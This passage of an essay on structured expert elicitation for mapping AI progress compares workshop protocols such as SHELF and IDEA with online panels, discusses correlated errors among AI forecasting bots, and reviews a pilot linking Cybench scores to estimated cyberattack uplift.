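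AI forecasters may share the human bias because they use the same methods. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most subjects, but it will lower forecasts for a technology whose progress keeps speeding up. Telling a bot to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't fix this. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the bot then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what follows from the assumption.

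The same bias could affect forecasts of harm. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of different sizes. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that they gave less than a 0.5 percent chance that AI would kill roughly a billion people by 2030, and less than 5 percent by 2050. If AI forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do, these numbers may be too low. The project also covers smaller losses, such as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. If those happen more often than forecast, readers will have a reason to raise their estimates for larger disasters too.

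### When everyone consults the same models

Bots tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using better models may not reduce this overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

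The table, calculated with the standard formula for correlated results, gives the number of independent forecasters that would produce an equally reliable average.

| Number of forecasters | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 339 (LEAP's experts) | 4.9 | 1.3 |

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a group of models that predicted COVID-19 cases. Combining the models improved on a simple baseline by 34 percent. The improvement would have been 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. It fell short mostly because their errors were correlated.

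It therefore helps to combine bots that differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to allocate five forecasts per question among models, using questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best mix used four different models. Two of them, Grok 4 and a specially trained open model, disagreed with the rest more often. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others.

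Human panels are starting to face the same problem because their members use AI for research. Riviere treats Mantic's system as another professional forecaster, which is sensible for one person. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger (2024) gave 991 people six questions and access to an AI assistant. With one unusual question excluded, an assistant designed to give good advice improved accuracy by 41 percent over a control group with a less advanced model, and even one designed to be overconfident improved it by 29 percent.

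But AI can make a panel's combined forecast less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. In a large panel, the average squared error of the combined forecast is roughly one member's squared error multiplied by the correlation between members' errors. If each member starts with a squared error of 1 and the correlation is 0.2, the panel's squared error is 0.20. If AI cuts each member's squared error by a quarter but raises the correlation to 0.4, the panel's rises to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. In this example, the panel benefits only if the correlation stays below about 0.27. The correlation in a real panel depends on how heavily its members rely on the models and whether they use the same ones.

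Organisers could hardly enforce a ban on AI online, but they can limit the damage. They can ask people to answer once before consulting a model and again afterwards, save both answers, and record which model each person used. If the second answers cluster around the model's forecast, organisers can give that cluster less weight. They can also give participants different evidence to read, which reduced herding in experiments with groups of AI models. Finally, they can run the models themselves and publish their forecasts beside the panel's first answers, so readers can see where people and machines disagree.

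## Online elicitation compared with workshops

The 2009 workshop failed to produce a roadmap, but that is weak evidence against workshops where experts learn to express uncertainty and write down private estimates before they talk, and where the facilitator has no research programme to defend. Many organisers now run workshops this way, sometimes by video.

### How a workshop runs

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a package of documents, templates and software for such workshops. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. If six roboticists wanted to estimate when a robot will first make coffee in ten strangers' homes in a row, a SHELF workshop would go roughly as follows.

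1. Before the meeting, the organisers put the main evidence in a dossier and ask the experts what is missing. This stops people from relying on whatever they read last.
2. A facilitator teaches the experts to express uncertainty in numbers and takes them through a practice question.
3. The group agrees exactly what it is estimating, such as whether a robot that breaks a cup still passes.
4. Each expert privately writes down the earliest and latest plausible years, say 2027 and 2060. The facilitator challenges these limits. If someone reported a first success in 2062, would the expert assume the report was wrong? If not, the range is too narrow. The expert then gives a median, perhaps 2034, and quartiles, perhaps 2031 and 2041, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts.
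5. The facilitator shows everyone's answers, asks people to explain the differences and draws out the quieter members.
6. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to adopt them as a personal view.

Preparing the experts takes a long time. In a 2014 SHELF workshop on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over, it took the whole morning, and the experts did not start on the main question until 2:15 pm. Experts can now do some of the training beforehand through an online course, which O'Hagan describes in *SHELF*. Written instructions alone can fail. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to collect expert judgments by email, the answers showed that experts had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

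The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also has private estimates and a discussion, but it doesn't require agreement. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for trials of treatments for rare diseases. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then states how confident they are, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies in that range. The organisers show everyone's ranges without names, the group discusses them, and each expert privately answers again.

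Because people choose their own confidence levels, an analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale. A simple way is to stretch each side in proportion. If $B$ is the best estimate, $L$ the lower limit, $C$ the stated confidence and $S$ the desired one, the new lower limit is

$$L' = B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

and the upper limit works the same way. An expert who says 2029 to 2037, with a best estimate of 2032 and 60 percent confidence, gets an 80 percent range of 2028 to late 2038.

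The analyst then combines the ranges, usually by averaging the lower limits, the best estimates and the upper limits separately. This can seriously misrepresent their views when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. If one expert's range is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2040 to 2060, the combined range is 2034 to 2046, which leaves out every year the first expert thought plausible. Jiang and colleagues also describe pooling whole probability distributions, which takes more work but is safer for mapping AI development because it would keep both clusters of dates.

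Organisers can run IDEA in person, by live video or by email. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and prefer video, which costs less than meeting in person and keeps people more engaged than email. An organiser therefore has to decide separately whether people meet in person and whether they talk at the same time. Experiments that compare "online" with "in person" often change both.

### Experiments comparing the formats

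Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of these four formats. In a nominal group, people estimate alone, talk face to face and then estimate alone again, much as in IDEA. Each group answered ten factual questions. For example, they estimated what percentage of American adults had completed four years of college in 2006, given that the figure was 17 percent in 1980.

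| Format | Average error, in percentage points | Questions on which it beat ordinary meetings | Questions on which it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | | |

The last two columns count only statistically significant differences. Over all ten questions, the formats did not differ significantly. But each format had only 11 groups, and Delphi's error was 22 percent lower than that of the meetings, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real advantage. Delphi was the only format that significantly improved on a simple average of members' estimates before they interacted.

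Participants rated nominal groups best on seven of eight measures, including satisfaction and effectiveness, and prediction markets worst on six. Participants in ordinary meetings found their groups cooperative but had the least confidence in the answers. These ratings matter for a mapping project that relies on the same experts returning for years.

The experiment probably understates the benefits of structured methods for eliciting opinion about AI. The students had similar general knowledge and no superior among them, whereas knowledge about AI is scattered among laboratories, and a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one. Graefe and Armstrong expect ordinary meetings to do worse in such conditions, but they did not test this. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment in which prediction markets and Delphi performed equally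 well on long-term forecasting problems, which are closer to AI milestones.

Energy researchers have instead compared in-person interviews with forms that experts fill in alone. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. They measured uncertainty as the gap between an expert's worst and best cases, divided by the median. After adjusting for differences in the experts' backgrounds and the technologies, they found that this measure was 33 percent larger in interviews than in forms completed online or by post.

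The extra width came from more optimistic best cases. Suppose an expert filling in a form gives a median cost of 100, a worst case of 150 and a best case of 60. The measure of uncertainty is then (150 − 60) / 100, or 0.9. If the measure rises by a third to 1.2 while the median and worst case stay the same, the best case falls to 30. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a good interviewer gets people to consider technical possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

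If that happens with AI too, it would be valuable, because forecasters have often underestimated benchmark progress. But the experts chose their format, so those willing to sit through an interview may already have had broader views, as Nemet and colleagues acknowledge. Since the forecasts were for 2030, the study also could not show whether wider ranges were more accurate.

Cruickshank, Baker and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*. They randomly assigned students to an interview or an online form and asked 20 questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the wait for a library lift at a given time. The interviewer probed people's reasons and asked what might make their estimates wrong. Thirty-nine people did the interview and 34 completed the form.

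On the seven comparable questions, neither format was more accurate overall, and the interviews did not produce wider ranges. People in both groups were badly overconfident. Their 90 percent ranges should have missed the truth about 10 percent of the time, but missed it 51 percent of the time online and 55 percent in person. This weakens the case that interviews reduce overconfidence, though students guessing lift times may have fewer possibilities to overlook than engineers thinking about a new technology.

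The other 13 questions were unusable, but they may be more instructive. For eight of them, the true answer lay outside the scale first shown on the online form. People could extend the scale, but the initial range still biased their answers. Two more had software faults, one was worded differently in the two formats, and the researchers couldn't find the true answer to the remaining two. Cruickshank and colleagues worry that in a real elicitation, where nobody knows the answer, the distorted results might have looked sound.

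An AI survey could easily have the same flaw. If the form shows a line running from 2035 to 2100, an expert who expects a milestone in 2028 may shift their answer towards 2035. Survey designers can avoid this by first asking for the expert's earliest and latest years and then drawing the line to fit them.

Studies in health care provide weaker evidence. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports no evidence that people who revised their estimates after group feedback differed in accuracy from those who did not. This casts some doubt on the value of repeated rounds, but the people who revised may have started out less accurate, in which case revising would have improved their estimates. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a worldwide study of foodborne disease for the World Health Organization, newly trained staff interviewed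 experts remotely. Individual experts were less accurate than is typical in more intensive exercises, but their combined judgments were acceptable. The study can't separate the effect of remote interviews from that of inexperienced interviewers.

### A pilot linking test scores to risk

None of these experiments concerned AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a live workshop online to estimate what a score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, implies about real cyberattacks. The scenario was a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company's systems. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of creating working malware at 25 percent without AI. The workshop's experts estimated the chance if the group had a language model that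 could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty.

The workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including people from the public and private sectors in each group. For each of five tasks, participants had seven and a half minutes to read about it and enter an estimate with a short reason in a shared spreadsheet. They then had five minutes to discuss their estimates and two and a half minutes to revise them.

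The experts estimated that the best models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

Very few people produced these numbers. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. They discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder tasks.

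The published individual answers also show how discussion affected the estimates. The table gives each group's average estimate before and after discussion for four of the five tasks. A task's difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed to complete it.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A, before and after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30, then 28 percent | 42, then 27 percent |
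| 42 minutes | 43, then 42 percent | 27, then 28 percent |
| 123 minutes | 40, then 39 percent | 30, then 30 percent |
| 244 minutes | 52, then 58 percent | 34, then 33 percent |

In the first row, one member of Group B moved from 75 percent to 30, probably because the discussion cleared up a misreading. In the last row, discussion widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25. The remaining members of Group A all ended between 55 and 60 percent, and both remaining members of Group B ended at 33. If only one group had met, its members would have seemed to agree firmly, and readers would have had no sign that another group might give a very different answer.

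Group A thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that hacking-contest tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On a map, the two groups would disagree about the strength of the arrow from "solves hacking contests" to "helps criminals attack companies". Murray and colleagues conclude that more contest tasks would not settle the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks.

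The pilot had other weaknesses. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or reliably, and they asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. Five minutes was not enough time to settle these questions.

A follow-up, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), keeps the two rounds of estimates and the group discussion but lets experts make their estimates in their own time over a longer period. Full risk models often have tens of quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability. At the pilot's 15 minutes per estimate, 30 quantities would take 37.5 hours.

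This approach makes updating easier because the experts judge what each capability would mean without having to predict when it will arrive. When a better model appears, an analyst can look up its score without calling the experts back. But models were already solving most of Cybench by the end of 2025, and a test can't measure further progress once models solve all of it. Organisers should therefore include some capability levels well beyond what existing tests measure.

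### Which format suits each part of the map

Live discussion seems most useful at the start, when a group is looking for milestones that nobody has listed. If one person mentions a robot hand, for example, another may ask what happens when it drops something, and that question can suggest a new milestone. Because a dozen people have limited knowledge between them, the organisers can ask a larger panel for suggestions beforehand and bring these to the meeting. Live discussion may also work online. *Medium-term consequences (5 years) of the Covid-19 crisis on work organization* describes a scenario exercise that a French workplace-safety institute moved online during the pandemic. Participation was very good, and the results looked comparable to those of earlier meetings, though the institute could not draw a firm conclusion.

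Discussion also helps clarify definitions. The Cybench participants found several ambiguities within two hours. In a survey of hundreds of people, respondents would have interpreted the same wording differently. A small group should therefore test the questions before a large group answers them. Jiang and colleagues recommend that two independent specialists also review them.

Drawing the arrows between milestones needs both workshops and online elicitation. People have to argue about why one milestone would help with another, which is easier in a live discussion. But a workshop can't examine hundreds of pairs of milestones, and the Cybench pilot suggests that workshop participants may talk each other into a consensus that other groups might not share. It is safer to have two or more groups draw maps separately and then ask a large online panel about the arrows on which they differ.

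Meeting in person has not been shown to make forecasts of milestone dates more accurate, and an online panel can be much larger and cover more questions. The organisers can still borrow from the energy interviews by asking for the fastest plausible route to a milestone before they ask for a median date. Nobody has shown that this makes AI forecasts more accurate, but it would be easy to try on half the panel.

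Updating clearly favours the online panel. Changing a number takes an expert a few minutes, while arranging a workshop can take months.

### Costs, seniority and drop-out

Workshops and online panels can use similar amounts of expert time. Fifteen people at a two-day workshop spend about 240 hours in total, not counting travel. One LEAP survey takes a median of 44 minutes, or roughly 249 hours across 339 experts, and costs about $56,500 in basic payments. The choice is therefore mostly between using a lot of time from a few experts and a little from many. Travel adds to the cost of a workshop and makes it harder for experts on other continents to attend. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* reports that live video let organisers of a medical trial quickly bring in 15 experts from four countries on a limited budget.

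Online elicitation may save less time than it appears to. Cruickshank and colleagues' online participants took a median of 36 minutes, compared with 90 for the interviews, but an online form needs more testing because no interviewer is there to notice when a question makes no sense.

Senior people are more likely to dominate a live discussion. This is more of a problem because publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy in research cited by Jiang and colleagues. Workshops on other subjects have managed to mix experience levels, with the professional groups in *Expert Status and Performance* ranging from relative novices to people with up to 50 years' experience. It helps to leave names off plots and to have a facilitator ask junior people to speak first. SHELF advises against inviting someone who will naturally defer to another participant.

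People can explain themselves more fully in conversation, but a well-designed form can also get useful explanations. Cruickshank and colleagues put an optional box for reasons beside each online question, and participants wrote something substantial in 94 percent of the boxes. Asking for a reason when someone gives a number probably works better than an optional discussion in a separate document, which participants in the 2020 Delphi on AI forecasting barely used.

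It is harder to judge which format better protects confidentiality. A lab employee may speak more freely in a small room where everyone has agreed not to attribute remarks, and SHELF's records list who took part without showing who said what. But the other participants, who may include competitors, still know who spoke. An anonymous form hides a respondent's identity from other participants, though the organisers may know it and an unusual detail could reveal it. In either format, employees still may not disclose what their employer has told them to keep secret.

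People drop out of both online elicitation and workshops. In Cruickshank and colleagues' experiment, 37 of the 45 people recruited for interviews (82 percent) answered everything, compared with 34 of the 47 who received the online link (72 percent). Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *EXPLICIT*, likewise associate remote elicitation with lower response rates and less help for the expert. But losing people does more damage to a workshop. If three of 15 experts leave, they may include the only one who knows about robot hands, while a panel of 300 that loses 60 will usually still have several experts on the subject.

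### Using both

Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought platforms would work best combined with scenario workshops. Energy researchers have tried a similar combination. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations for Policy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) discusses how combining online tools with in-person group discussions affects the usefulness of the results. No one has tested a full sequence of online elicitation and workshops on AI, but the evidence suggests a reasonable order.

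1. A small workshop builds the structure. About 15 people, in at least two separate groups, start from milestones that a wider panel has suggested. They write definitions, draw arrows and record the reasons for each one. Where the groups disagree, the organisers keep both versions.
2. A few outsiders then try to answer the questions and explain aloud what they think each one means. The organisers rewrite any question that two people understand differently.
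3. A large online panel supplies the numbers. If 339 experts each answered 20 of the 272 conditional questions for the canaries map over two or three surveys, every question would get about 25 answers. With the spread of opinion in LEAP's question about work hours, the typical sampling error would be about three percentage points.
4. The panel updates its forecasts every few months, and sooner after a surprising result. AI forecasters can update theirs more often, as long as the organisers publish them separately.
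5. The organisers call a second workshop when the map breaks. They should decide in advance what counts as a break, or they may explain away each surprise as it comes.

One sign of a break is that AI reaches a milestone without first reaching the ones it supposedly needed. Another is that too many results fall outside the panel's ranges. If the ranges are meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, about four of 20 results should fall outside them. If the questions were unrelated, nine or more would fall outside by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But AI questions are usually related, so one burst of progress could push nine results outside their ranges even if the arrows between milestones are still correct. In that case the panel needs to change its dates, which it can do online.

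A second workshop is worth the cost when events happened in a different order from the one the map predicted. The organisers should invite some people who expected the surprise, some who did not and some who missed the first workshop, and give them the recorded reasons for the arrows that failed. For the canaries map, the group would have to judge whether the general training that bypassed symbol-like representation could also bypass flexible memory.
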